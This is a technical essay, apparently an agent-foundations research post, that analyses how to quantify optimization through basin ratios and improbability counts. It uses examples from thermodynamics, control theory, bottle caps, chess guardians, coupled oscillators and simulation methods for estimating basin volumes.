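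Flint is right that these numbers don't locate an optimizer. They show how much the system depends on a part, but don't distinguish the part that pursues the goal from the parts that keep the system running. Replacing a part separates the two better than removing it. A healthy liver from someone who never cared about money would work just as well, so measured against that default, the liver contributes 0 bits. If the robot's program were replaced with one for a different goal, the robot would move the ball somewhere else.

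A tree is harder to divide. Flint considers whether its DNA might be the engine, since DNA stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, and changing a few copies probably won't affect the tree's growth. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell, which needs the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Changing every copy might kill the tree, but a dead tree is a poor baseline for a living one because it rots as well as failing to grow. A motionless default still works for the tree because it doesn't require singling out any part. The credit is then the tree's basin ratio.

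## Why conserved volume gives zero bits

A tree's basin ratio, like any other, depends on how one measures sets of starting states. Phase-space volume, a natural measure in classical mechanics, gives every target in an isolated system a basin ratio of exactly zero. A system's phase space contains every combination of the positions and momenta of its parts, where momentum is mass times velocity.

### Liouville's theorem

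By Liouville's theorem, any set of states keeps its volume as an isolated mechanical system evolves, although its shape may change. For example, many copies of a particle coasting along a line, with slightly different positions and speeds, can fill a rectangle in phase space. As the faster copies move ahead of the slower ones, the rectangle leans over into a parallelogram with the same base and height, and therefore the same area.

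*Liouville's theorem and the second law* gives a short proof. Take a tiny rectangle of states with width dq in position and height dp in momentum. The energy H determines how both quantities change. Position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q. Over a short time dt, the area becomes:

new area = dq × (1 + k dt) × dp × (1 − k dt), where k = ∂²H/∂p∂q

The two changes cancel, apart from a term in dt² that vanishes as the time steps get shorter.

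Now let B be the set of states that the dynamics carry into a target T after a fixed time. B turns into T, so the two sets have the same volume:

basin ratio = log₂ [volume of B ÷ volume of T] = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

For every target T and every length of time, a system started at random is no more likely to be in T at the end than at the beginning.

The same result holds for a finite number of states if the dynamics are reversible, meaning that no two starting states lead to the same end state. The 1,024-state system isn't reversible, because 64 starting states lead to each target state. Its states therefore can't completely describe an isolated system. Something outside the description must still differ between those 64 cases after they reach the same target state.

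*Jaynes on Entropy* states that a machine can reliably take every state that fits description A to some state that fits description B only if B has at least as much volume as A. Flint's definition instead requires a large basin to lead to a small target.

The theorem applies to where a system is at a given moment, not to every state it passes through. Wherever a clock hand with 12 positions starts, it points to twelve at some time in the next 12 hours. If passing through counted as success, the ratio would be 12, which gives log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. But at any given moment, only one of the 12 starts has the hand pointing to twelve, so the ratio is 1 and gives zero bits. Flint's systems have to stay at their targets, and in an isolated system the states that stay in T already fill it, which leaves no room for others to arrive.

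### A mushroom in a sealed box

A commenter on Flint's essay raised this problem in terms of entropy and concluded that no closed physical system meets the definition. The tree might be an exception because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so the commenter instead considered a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom should be one too. But there are far more ways to arrange the atoms into a grown mushroom than into soil with its nutrients still unused.

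The objection is correct if we measure by phase-space volume, but the basin is then a strange one. Let T be all the states of the box with a grown mushroom in it, and choose a time long enough for any mushroom to rot. Because the laws of mechanics are reversible, the states that evolve into T over that time are the states that mushrooms turn into, with every velocity reversed. Nearly all of these look like a rotten mushroom that is about to reassemble itself, and only a tiny fraction are boxes of fresh spores. We wouldn't count a reassembling mushroom as a likely starting state, but the volume measure gives it as much weight as any other state.

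Someone replying to the commenter accepted that closed systems don't optimize and returned to one of Flint's suggestions, an external power source. They added that the system also needs somewhere to put its entropy, and that a system with X bits of optimization must get rid of at least X bits of entropy. They were right that the entropy has to go somewhere, but the X-bit minimum doesn't hold in general.

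Even Flint's ball in a valley depends on its surroundings, because without friction it would roll back and forth forever. With friction, the ball's energy heats the ground, and the volume of a set of ball states shrinks if we describe only the ball. Suppose the ball runs on a track and friction would halve its speed every second on level ground. The phase-space area of any set of ball states then halves every second, whatever the shape of the valley. The set of starting states carried into a fixed target doubles in area with each extra second, so the log ratio of basin to target grows by 1 bit per second until the basin includes every permitted starting state.

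### Swapping a switch with its surroundings

A model of Yudkowsky's switch shows that leaving the surroundings out of the target isn't enough to produce bits. In the model, a single bit, called the bath, represents everything around the switch. A reversible operation swaps the values of the switch and the bath. Success means that the switch ends at 1.

The first number in each joint state is the switch's value. The swap leaves the switch at 1 from two starting states, (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the target also contains two states, (1, 0) and (1, 1). If all four joint states are equally likely, the log ratio of basin measure to target measure is log₂ (2 ÷ 2), or 0 bits. The switch ends at 1 half the time, as it would have without the swap.

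Now suppose someone sets the bath to 1 beforehand. The switch still starts at 1 half the time, but it always ends at 1, so the log ratio is log₂ (1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. This bit comes from the prepared bath, whose value was known before the swap. After the swap, the bath holds the switch's old value, which nobody knows. A second swap would put that value back, so forcing another switch to 1 takes a fresh bath bit set to 1.

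A partly prepared bath buys a fraction of a bit:

| Chance that the bath starts at 1 | Chance that the switch ends at 1 | Basin ratio | Fall in the switch's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 75% | 75% | 0.58 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.85 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The fall in entropy, unlike the basin ratio, accounts for the failures, so it is smaller unless the switch always ends at 1 or the swap makes no difference.

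In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the waste photon acts as the bath and carries away one bit of entropy. Yudkowsky argues that if our preferences didn't distinguish the switch from the photon, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible.

The explanation depends on dark surroundings as well as indifference to the photon. He sends the photon "into the void", but if the surroundings were full of random photons, they would act like the random bath and spoil the switch's setting as often as they fixed it.

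His claim about the second law is also too strong, because the law forbids narrowing the whole range of possible states but not moving that range to better states. Suppose the bath starts at 1, nobody knows the switch's value, and someone ranks the four joint states (switch, bath) from best to worst as (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1). Flipping the bath bit moves the system from (1, 1) to (1, 0), or from (0, 1) to (0, 0), so it rises two places either way. The flip is reversible and exports no entropy, even though this person cares about both variables.

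### Groups of states, and the universe as a whole

Physicists usually group exact states into cells, a step called coarse-graining. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) notes that this changes how entropy behaves. Entropy over exact states stays constant when the dynamics preserve volume. Entropy over cells usually rises even without noise, because the cells don't distinguish between nearby trajectories.

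Coarse-graining alone doesn't produce bits either. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, December 2025) describes how to turn exact dynamics into a random process on cells. The chance of moving from one cell to another is the fraction of the first cell's volume that flows into the second. It assumes that this chance doesn't depend on earlier cells. By Liouville's theorem, a distribution that gives each cell probability in proportion to its volume then never changes, so a target made of whole cells is exactly as likely at the end as at the start.

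Counting every cell equally gives a different result. For a box of 100 gas molecules, the cells could be the possible numbers of molecules in the left half, from 0 to 100. Once the gas has mixed, this number has a 96.5% chance of being from 40 to 60. Those are 21 of the 101 cells, so if all cells are equally likely at the start, the chance rises from 20.8% to 96.5%, which gives 2.2 bits. If one weights each cell by the number of arrangements it contains, the chance is 96.5% both before and after mixing, which gives 0 bits.

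*The ground of optimization* applies similar reasoning to the whole universe. The universe is moving towards thermal equilibrium, so one might take equilibrium as the target and all possible configurations as the basin. But almost all configurations are already at or near equilibrium, and the exceptions are those with stars and galaxies. If the exceptions make up a small share s of all configurations, the ratio is log₂ [1 ÷ (1 − s)], or about 1.44s bits. Flint concludes that the universe doesn't qualify, or is at best an "extremely weak optimizing system". For a fixed time, the number of bits is exactly zero because volume is conserved, so as much volume leaves equilibrium through rare fluctuations as enters it.

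This conclusion depends on drawing the starting state from all possible configurations. If we include only universes that begin with stars and galaxies, the probability of equilibrium eventually rises from zero to nearly 1, and the ratio is infinite. With volume as the baseline, the improbability count for reaching equilibrium is close to zero regardless of how the universe began. In this case, the count fits Flint's judgement better than a basin ratio based on realistic starts does.

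### How much a controller has to know

Touchette and Lloyd also asked how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller measures it first. They proved the following limit:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller uses its measurement. ΔH_open is the largest fall it could achieve without measuring. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit of mutual information lets the controller reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without measuring.

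In their example, a controller can either leave a bit alone or flip it. Neither action reduces the entropy of an unknown bit, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that reads the bit correctly can flip it only when it is 1. The bit then always ends at 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to reduce the entropy by one bit.

In their later paper *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that ΔH_open is the largest fall in entropy over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. A system with four equally likely states shows why this matters. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, state 3 to state 2, and state 4 to state 3. The other sends states 3 and 4 to state 1, state 1 to state 2, and state 2 to state 3. If the controller knows nothing about the state, either action lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5.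 A controller that knows which pair the system is in has 1 bit of information and can always reach state 1, a fall of 2 bits. That is more than the 0.5-bit fall without information plus the 1 bit of information. But if the system starts out equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, the first action alone removes 1 bit, so ΔH_open is 1 and the limit is exactly 2.

The proof treats the controller, once it has taken a measurement, as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of states. Measuring reduces the uncertainty by I(X; C) on average, and the action can then reduce it by at most ΔH_open. Someone who doesn't know what the controller measured is at least as uncertain about the result as the controller is.

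The bound limits how much entropy can fall, but the basin ratio can exceed it. Suppose a sensor reads a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and misreads it 10% of the time. The sensor provides 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by the same amount. But the chance of success rises from 50% to 90%, which is a basin ratio of 0.85 bits. This bound is for a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the bound, and other strategies may not.

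Sometimes a controller needs information just to keep a system where it is. Touchette and Lloyd simulated controlling the logistic map, a chaotic equation in which small differences between states tend to grow with each step. For one of their target points, an interval of states stretches by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so the controller must gather at least 0.59 bits per step to stop the range from spreading. About 10,000 simulated trajectories, controlled using a sensor that rounded its readings, stayed within a range close to the theoretical minimum.

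### Where the entropy goes

Daniel C's post divides the world into an agent, the system it optimizes and the rest of the environment. The agent can reduce the system's entropy by releasing waste heat into the environment, by filling its own memory, or by using information it already has about the system.

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules. It opens a small door for molecules coming from the left and closes it for those coming from the right, until all the molecules are on the right. You can't tell from the gas alone where each one started. Under reversible laws, that information must still exist somewhere, so the demon's memory has to hold it and fills up as the demon sorts.

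An agent that already has information about a system can use it to lower the system's entropy without raising entropy elsewhere. Suppose the system is a random bit and the agent holds a perfect copy. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the pair, because the two bits are always equal. If the agent flips the system's bit whenever its copy is 1, the system always ends at 0 and the copy doesn't change. The system's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, while the agent's entropy and the pair's both stay at 1 bit. Making the copy, however, had already used up a blank bit of the agent's memory. The demon does the copying and the sorting in a single step.

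A finite memory eventually fills up, and the room left in it seems to be a physical fact. But ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution, and so on an observer's beliefs. Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy, which in the simplest case is the Kolmogorov complexity of a description of the state. If a demon's memory holds 1,000 alternating zeros and ones, a short program can reproduce them, so the demon can compress the record and free most of the space. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) prove a version of the second law for algorithmic entropy in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*.

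Algorithmic entropy makes the resources for optimization less dependent on the observer. It doesn't determine the target, since a memory full of zeros has a short description whether or not anyone wants zeros. Daniel C considers the remaining dependence on the programming language small for realistic computers.

### Why a bit has no fixed price

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one random bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forcing Yudkowsky's switch to 1 releases at least this much heat if nobody knows its position and no prepared bit is available.

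The rule of exporting X bits for X bits of optimization fails because the minimum heat depends on how many bits the entropy falls, which usually differs from the bits of optimization. The 1,024-state system has a basin ratio of 6 bits, but its entropy falls by only 1.5 bits, so its minimum heat at 300 kelvin is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per run. The system that reaches a 64-state target from all 1,024 starting states has a basin ratio of only 4 bits, but its entropy also falls by 4 bits, so it must release at least 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, more than twice as much.

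If the starting state is known, there may be nothing to erase. Someone who knows that the switch is at 0 can flip it reversibly, with no minimum heat, yet the improbability count is still 1 bit if the baseline gives each position a probability of one half. The count also depends on the choice of measure. Recording energy instead of speed raised the automatic brake's ratio from 2 bits to 4 without making the brake any hotter.

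Even for a fixed computation, the heat released depends on the physical machine that runs it. In *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019) compare two physical versions of the same Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, that release different amounts of heat. They design one to be thermodynamically reversible when its input bits are random. The other generates no more heat, up to an added constant, than any version whose heat output a computer could calculate.

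## Cases where the two counts disagree

Most disagreements between the two counts arise because only the whole-space count includes the bits needed to start in the basin. These bits account for the entire gap in the first four systems below. In the last system, the target lies outside the basin, so those bits do not explain the difference.

| System | Basin ratio | Whole-space count | Count with the basin as baseline |
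|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle holding N molecules | 0 bits | N bits | 0 bits |
| Guardian of a chess position | 0 bits | 142 bits | 0 bits |
| Thirty coins that happen to land heads | 0 bits | 30 bits | 0 bits |
| Ball placed by hand in a small dip | 2 bits | 20.3 bits | 2 bits |
| One-step solver with a single starting state | −10 bits | 54 bits | infinite |

### Bottle caps

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticizes definitions, including Yudkowsky's, on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system. A bottle without its lid would lose water through evaporation or when someone knocked it over, so the lid seems to optimize for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the lid is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. He credits the example to Abram Demski.

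Suppose each of N water molecules is equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle. The probability that all of them are inside is 1 in 2ᴺ, so a full bottle scores N bits. For half a litre of water, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint replies that the basin and the target are the same set. Only arrangements in which the bottle is already full lead to a full bottle, so the basin ratio is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. He adds that a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in, but recognizes that this is the same point. A rock on a beach is not an optimizing system for the same reason, since its molecules merely stay together.

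The dynamics determine the basin, though a commenter on his essay thought this result depended on an arbitrary choice of basin. She imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out, so that every molecule in a sealed room eventually ends up in the bottle. Declaring the basin equal to the target would make this cap fail the definition too. Under the cap's actual dynamics, however, all 2ᴺ arrangements lead to a full bottle, so the ratio is N bits, compared with 0 for an ordinary cap. The whole-space count for a full bottle is N bits with either cap. The one-way cap would be another Maxwell's demon, and at 300 kelvin it would have to release at least 48 kilojoules of heat to fill the half-litre bottle.

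Filan compares the capped bottle with one that has no cap, which is a counterfactual baseline. The result then depends on where the molecules start. If all N molecules start inside, and without the cap each would end up equally likely to be inside or outside, the cap provides N bits of optimization. If they start in a random arrangement, it provides 0 bits, because the chance of finding them all inside is 1 in 2ᴺ with or without the cap.

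Filan didn't find the example very compelling, because "rigid object" is a simpler description of a lid than "optimizer", so Yudkowsky's message-length test excludes it. He was uneasy about relying on that test, since it might also exclude a system that optimizes badly in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code. He wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that one could identify an optimizer without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no such definition. The basin ratio gives the answer he wanted for the lid, but it isn't the kind of definition he was looking for, because a basin is defined by how the system behaves.

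### Guarding a chess position

Another commenter thought that requiring the basin to be larger than the target "seems to needlessly rule out" the goal of preserving the status quo. Their example was a very capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and stops caring once anything disturbs it. The basin again equals the target, so the log ratio is 0 bits however capable the AI is. There are about 4.6 × 10⁴² ways to place the 32 pieces on the 64 squares. If they are all equally likely, the whole-space count for keeping the position intact is about 142 bits.

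A guardian that repairs damage has a positive log ratio. If it can put back any one piece that has moved to an empty square, the basin contains the intact position and 32 × 32 damaged ones, so the log ratio is log₂ 1,025, or just over 10 bits. If it can restore the position from any arrangement, the log ratio is 142 bits.

The original guardian still seems to be doing something, which we can measure by comparing the basin ratios with and without it. Suppose a cat knocks the pieces to the floor with probability 1/2 each night unless the guardian stops it, and nobody picks them up. Without the guardian, an intact position survives 30 nights with probability 1 in 2³⁰, so the basin ratio is −30 bits. With the guardian, it is 0. The guardian therefore adds 30 bits over 30 nights, and 1 more bit each night after that. The commenter is right that a positive basin ratio is a poor test of whether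 something pursues a goal, but the change in the ratio does reflect this goal.

A glass case over the board would score the same 30 bits, which is the problem Filan raised. A commenter on his post suggested that a real optimizer succeeds in a much wider range of circumstances. The commenter's example was a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which no human could expect to remove from the bottle. Someone asked in reply how to count and weight the circumstances, since boulders outperform people at some tasks under realistic conditions.

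The case's credit depends on the weight given to each kind of disturbance. If half of the disturbances come from visitors who lift the case, the position survives each night under glass with probability 3/4. After 30 nights, the case has about 17.5 bits of credit, while a guardian that also stops visitors has 30. If all the disturbances come from cats, the case and the guardian have equal credit.

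### Luck and careful placement

Thirty fair coins all land heads about once in a billion tries, so the outcome scores 30 bits for improbability. Coins on a table stay as they fell, so the basin contains only the target arrangement, thirty heads. The log ratio of basin to target is therefore 0, and all 30 bits come from the improbability of the starting arrangement.

A different baseline can remove most of these bits. If each coin is weighted to land heads 90% of the time, the same outcome scores 4.6 bits, and if every coin has two heads, it scores 0. The baseline can also allow for selection. If 2³⁰ people each toss thirty fair coins, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all heads, so someone who hears only about the luckiest person should count 0.66 bits.

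A person could instead keep tossing any coin that shows tails. If the coins start in a random arrangement, each one shows heads with probability 3/4 after one round, and the log ratio is about 17.5 bits. After six rounds it is 29.7 bits. The person ends up with the same thirty heads that the lucky toss produced, so an observer can't tell the two processes apart from the outcome alone. The observer would have to disturb the coins and see whether the heads come back.

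The two counts can differ widely when the basin is small, even if the system does some optimization. Suppose a field 100 metres square contains one dip with a radius of 10 centimetres, and any ball that starts in the dip comes to rest within 5 centimetres of its centre. The target covers a quarter of the dip, so the log ratio of basin to target is 2 bits. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, the whole-space count for a success is 20.3 bits. Someone who places the ball in the dip supplies the other 18.3 bits.

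If the baseline describes a person who always lets go somewhere in the dip, with no tendency towards the centre, the count falls to 2 bits. If we instead make the person part of the system, and they fetch the ball from wherever it lies, every point on the field belongs to the basin and the basin ratio rises to 20.3 bits. Either change makes the counts agree, but the first measures what the dip does, while the second measures what the person and the dip do together.

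### A solver that takes one step

A commenter on Flint's essay raised a different objection, that his definition "inherently requires time" because it needs an initial state and a final state in the same space. The commenter's counterexample was a program that minimizes a convex (bowl-shaped) function by working out its slope symbolically and solving for the point where the slope is zero. The program finds the answer without gradually improving an estimate.

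The respondent asked why this was a problem, and whether it was just inelegant that one can't tell from a single moment whether optimization is happening. The commenter answered that the usual mathematical problem of finding the input that maximizes a function doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if the solution had to. Someone else suggested using "maximize" for finding the best value and "optimize" for improving step by step.

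The improbability count is easy to compute for this program because it depends only on the outcome. If the answer is a 64-bit number and 1,024 values are close enough to count as correct, a success scores log₂(2⁶⁴ ÷ 2¹⁰), or 54 bits.

The basin ratio depends on how we describe the states. Suppose the description records whether the program has finished. Only finished states can be in the target, so if we count only unfinished states as starts, the basin and the target don't overlap. A program that always starts from one state, with its memory cleared, then scores log₂ (1 ÷ 1,024), or −10 bits, although it never fails. If it can start with anything in its 64-bit output register, it scores 54 bits. In both cases, the surprisal of hitting the target in a draw from the basin is infinite, because the basin contains no target states.

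If finished states stay as they are, we can count them as starting states too. The basin then includes the target, and the program with one unfinished starting state gets log₂ (1,025 ÷ 1,024), or about 0.001 bits. We can also describe only the output register, which may hold any number before the program runs. The basin then contains all 2⁶⁴ values, and both counts give 54 bits.

One participant in the discussion took the second approach. The original commenter objected that it would count every deterministic program with an output as an optimizer, and the participant answered, "Pretty much, yes". The commenter still expected a definition to explain why the solver is an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program.

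Including the problem in the state partly achieves this. Suppose an input register holds a randomly chosen problem, each problem has exactly one correct 64-bit answer, and each answer is correct for equally many problems. At the start, the output register holds the right answer with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. The solver raises that probability to 1, so its log ratio is 64 bits. A program that always prints the same number is still right with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴, so its log ratio is 0 bits.

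This is close to a distinction Kosoy draws in her review of *The ground of optimization*, where she writes that "agency = optimization + learning". In her view, an agent must be able to steer a whole class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in. The solver doesn't learn, but it too gets its bits from working across a range of problems.

The commenter's other examples included a system that tests many options at once and keeps the best, without improving any of them. Suppose it draws 1,024 random options, and success means finding one in the top 1/1,024 of all outcomes. It succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single draw, which is a log ratio of 9.3 bits.

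### How large a push a system survives

Neither count measures what Flint calls robustness, which depends on the size of the pushes a system can recover from. If the target is a ball in 100 dimensions, halving its radius divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰ and adds 100 bits to both counts. But the edge of the basin hasn't moved, so the system recovers from the same pushes as before.

Doubling the basin's radius also adds 100 bits to the basin ratio, and in this case the system does survive pushes twice as large. The whole-space count stays the same because the target hasn't changed. A gain of 100 bits in the ratio could therefore come from doubling either the precision or the tolerance. Even a 10% overestimate of the basin's radius adds about 14 bits to the ratio.

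The basin ratio depends only on the basin's volume, and a system with a larger basin doesn't necessarily survive larger perturbations. This seems to conflict with Kosoy's claim that Flint's clause about perturbations is redundant. She is right that anyone who knows exactly which states are in the basin can work out which perturbations the system survives, but the volume alone isn't enough to work this out.

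For example, one basin might be a square with sides of 10, and another a strip 100 long and 1 wide. Both have an area of 100, so if each has a target of area 0.01 at its centre, the log ratio is 13.3 bits for both. The smallest push from the centre that leaves the basin is 5 for the square but only 0.5 for the strip.

One way to include tolerance is to count only the starts from which the system still reaches the target after any single push up to a stated size. For an immediate push of up to 0.4, this leaves an area of 84.6 in the square and 19.8 in the strip, and the log ratios become 13.0 and 11.0 bits. The result depends on the measure of distance as well as the measure of volume.

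### Basins with tentacles

In many dimensions, the difference between volume and tolerance can be enormous. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, published in *Physical Review Letters*, studied a ring of identical Kuramoto oscillators, a standard model of synchronization. Each oscillator has a phase θ, its position in a repeating cycle, and adjusts it towards the phases of its two neighbours:

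rate of change of θᵢ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The ring can settle with all phases equal (q = 0) or in a twisted state, where the phase makes q full turns over one trip around the ring. With 83 oscillators, the states from q = −20 to q = 20 are stable, so there are 41 attractors.

Earlier researchers disagreed about basin sizes. One team started the ring from random phases and found that the sizes fell as e^(−kq²), where k is a constant. Another team calculated the distance from each twisted state to the edge of its basin, treated the basin as a hypercube of that size, and got a formula that approaches e^(−4|q|) for large rings. Under the hypercube formula, the six-turn basin in a ring of 83 oscillators is about 41 bits smaller than the basin of the synchronized state, so at most one random start in two trillion could reach it. Zhang and Strogatz found that about one in 3,200 did.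 *The size of the sync basin resolved* (2025) also supports the e^(−kq²) law.

Zhang and Strogatz investigated why the hypercubes failed by pushing each twisted state in 1,000 random directions and recording how far it went before first leaving its basin. They compared these distances with the distances from random starting points to the attractors those points eventually reached. The two sets hardly overlapped, because most of each basin lay farther out than where the pushes first left it. Hypercubes based on the pushes covered at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, although the real basins together fill it, so this method underestimates the basins' combined volume by about 113 bits.

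The authors also followed larger and larger pushes away from an attractor and found that they often left its basin and entered it again further out. They concluded that each basin is like an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and long tentacles that hold nearly all of the volume. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) reports that more than 99% of a basin's points are in the tentacles. For this ring, the share is much closer to 100%.

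They argue by counting that such basins should be common. If every basin fitted into a hypercube half as wide as the state space, filling the space for 83 oscillators would take at least 2⁸³ basins. Even with hypercubes nine tenths as wide, it would take about 6,300, and the ring has 41. Some basins must therefore stretch across the space. This doesn't prove that they have tentacles, as the authors acknowledge, because a system with a single attractor has one basin that fills the whole space.

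Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved the octopus picture for a similar ring in which the coupling keeps getting stronger until neighbours are half a cycle apart. His results make it possible to compare several distances in the same basin. For the synchronized state of 10,000 oscillators, measured in radians across all the phases together:

| | Distance from the attractor |
|---|---|
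| Smallest push that reaches the edge of the basin | 2.2 |
| Typical push in a random direction | about 50 |
| Typical starting point inside the basin | 181 |

The basin fills about 1.4% of the state space, so starting inside it takes only 6.2 bits. From the attractor, turning two neighbouring oscillators slightly more than a quarter of a cycle in opposite directions is enough to leave the basin. Most starting points are far more fragile. Groisman's formula for how close random points are to the basin's edges implies that fewer than one start in ten trillion is safe from every push of size 0.007. The basin ratio counts all the others as successes too, because they reach the target if undisturbed.

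Groisman warns that a straight line re-entering a basin doesn't show that the basin has tentacles. Phases repeat after a full cycle, so a long enough line returns to almost any region. He therefore looked at lines on which no phase moves by more than half a cycle, and found that a typical line crosses about n/4 basin edges in a ring of n oscillators. The pushes in the 2021 study also stayed within half a cycle, so his warning doesn't apply to them. His proofs of these distances don't cover the original sine coupling.

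Some high-dimensional basins have no tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) finds a basin that is only a compact core in a model of swarmalators, which are oscillators that also move through space. The paper attributes the difference to how the parts interact. On a ring, each oscillator responds only to its neighbours, so local rearrangements can lead from a distant state to the attractor, whereas each swarmalator responds to an average over all the others. When the researchers gave distant starts on the ring a small second push, half ended up in a different twisted state.

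A system's resistance to small disturbances can increase while its basin shrinks. In *Deeper but smaller*, Zhang, Skardal and colleagues (2024) added interactions among groups of three or more oscillators. The twisted states became more stable against small disturbances, but their basins became much smaller. The basin ratio for a fixed target around one of these states would therefore fall.

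## Estimating basin and target sizes in real systems

Researchers have to estimate basin and target sizes by simulation for anything much more complicated than Flint's ten-line program. Most estimate only one of the two. Studies of physical systems usually measure the basin, while studies of neural networks usually measure something closer to the target.

### Counting successful starts

The simplest way to estimate m(B) is to draw random starting states from m, run the system from each one, and divide the number of successes by the number of runs. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, give the standard error for N runs and a true probability S:

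standard error = √[S(1 − S) ÷ N]

The error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the method works for large systems as long as S isn't tiny. Dividing by S ln 2 converts a small error into bits:

error in bits ≈ 1.44 × √[(1 − S) ÷ (N × S)]

The 1,024-state system reaches its target from a quarter of its states. With 1,000 random starts, the estimate of log₂ [1 ÷ m(B)] would be about 2 bits, with a standard error of 0.08 bits.

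When S is small, the error depends almost entirely on the number of successes. An error of 0.1 bits requires about 208 successes. If m(B) is 2⁻⁵⁰, a single success takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ runs on average. At a million runs per second, that is 36 years, and 208 successes would take about 7,400 years. A search with no successes gives only a lower limit on −log₂ m(B). If a billion runs all fail, we can be 95% confident that m(B) is below 3 in a billion, so −log₂ m(B) is above 28 bits.

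In a 2013 *Nature Physics* paper, Menck and three co-authors proposed this probability as a measure of stability and called it "basin stability". The random starts represent states of the system after a disturbance knocks it off its attractor, so m describes which disturbances are likely. Basin stability is then the probability that the system returns to the attractor.

Schultz and colleagues tested the method on a damped pendulum with a periodic driving force, whose basins have fractal boundaries. When they ran the same 50 starts at different numerical precisions, some ended on different attractors. But when they estimated the basin sizes from 1,000 starts, most estimates stayed within one standard error of the one made at the highest precision. The method did worse on a map with three basins so finely mixed that any region containing part of one also contains parts of the others. Rounding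 changed those estimates by up to 50%, or about 0.6 bits if the estimate is too high and 1 bit if it is too low. More runs wouldn't remove this error. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at a lower precision and checking whether it changes by more than the sampling error.

The disturbances can also be limited to one part of a system. *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015) defines basin stability for a single node by disturbing that node's phase and frequency while all the others start at their synchronized values. A node can have a basin stability of 100% under this definition even if the basin is a tiny part of the whole configuration space.

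Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026), in *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, took direct sampling close to its practical limit. They placed 67 identical soft spheres at random in a box and let overlapping spheres push each other apart until they settled into a stable arrangement, called a jammed packing. In about two billion runs, they found more than ten million packings at least twice, and the basins of these packings filled over 98% of the space of starting arrangements. The largest basin was about 10⁸ times the size of the smallest one found twice, so selecting a start in a given basin takes roughly 3 to 30 bits, depending on the basin. Estimates near 30 bits are imprecise, with a standard error of about 1 bit for a basin found only twice. With 151 spheres, the basins they found more than once filled only about 11% of the space.

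The spheres had to be identical for this to work. If each one had a label, every basin would split into 67! smaller ones, and the number of bits needed to start in a particular basin would rise by about 314. As with the dummy variables, the factor of 67! cancels in the basin ratio if the target also specifies the labels.

### Working outwards from a known volume

Physicists can measure much smaller basins by starting at the attractor instead of waiting for random starts to find it. Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, introduced this approach for packings. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, describe a later version, which works roughly as follows:

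1. Find a packing by following the energy downhill from some starting point.
2. Choose a ball around the packing that fits entirely inside its basin. A standard formula gives the ball's volume.
3. Take a random walk inside the basin. At each proposed step, follow the energy downhill from the new point, and reject the step if it leads to a different packing.
4. Repeat the walk with imaginary springs of different strengths pulling the walker towards the packing. A strong spring keeps the walker near the ball, and without a spring it can wander through the whole basin.
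5. Compare walks with similar spring strengths. The overlap between them gives the ratio of the effective volumes they explore.
6. Multiply the ball's volume by all of these ratios to get the basin's volume.

The negative natural logarithm of an effective volume has the same form as a free energy in physics. Multiplying the ratios is therefore the same as adding free-energy differences from the ball outwards.

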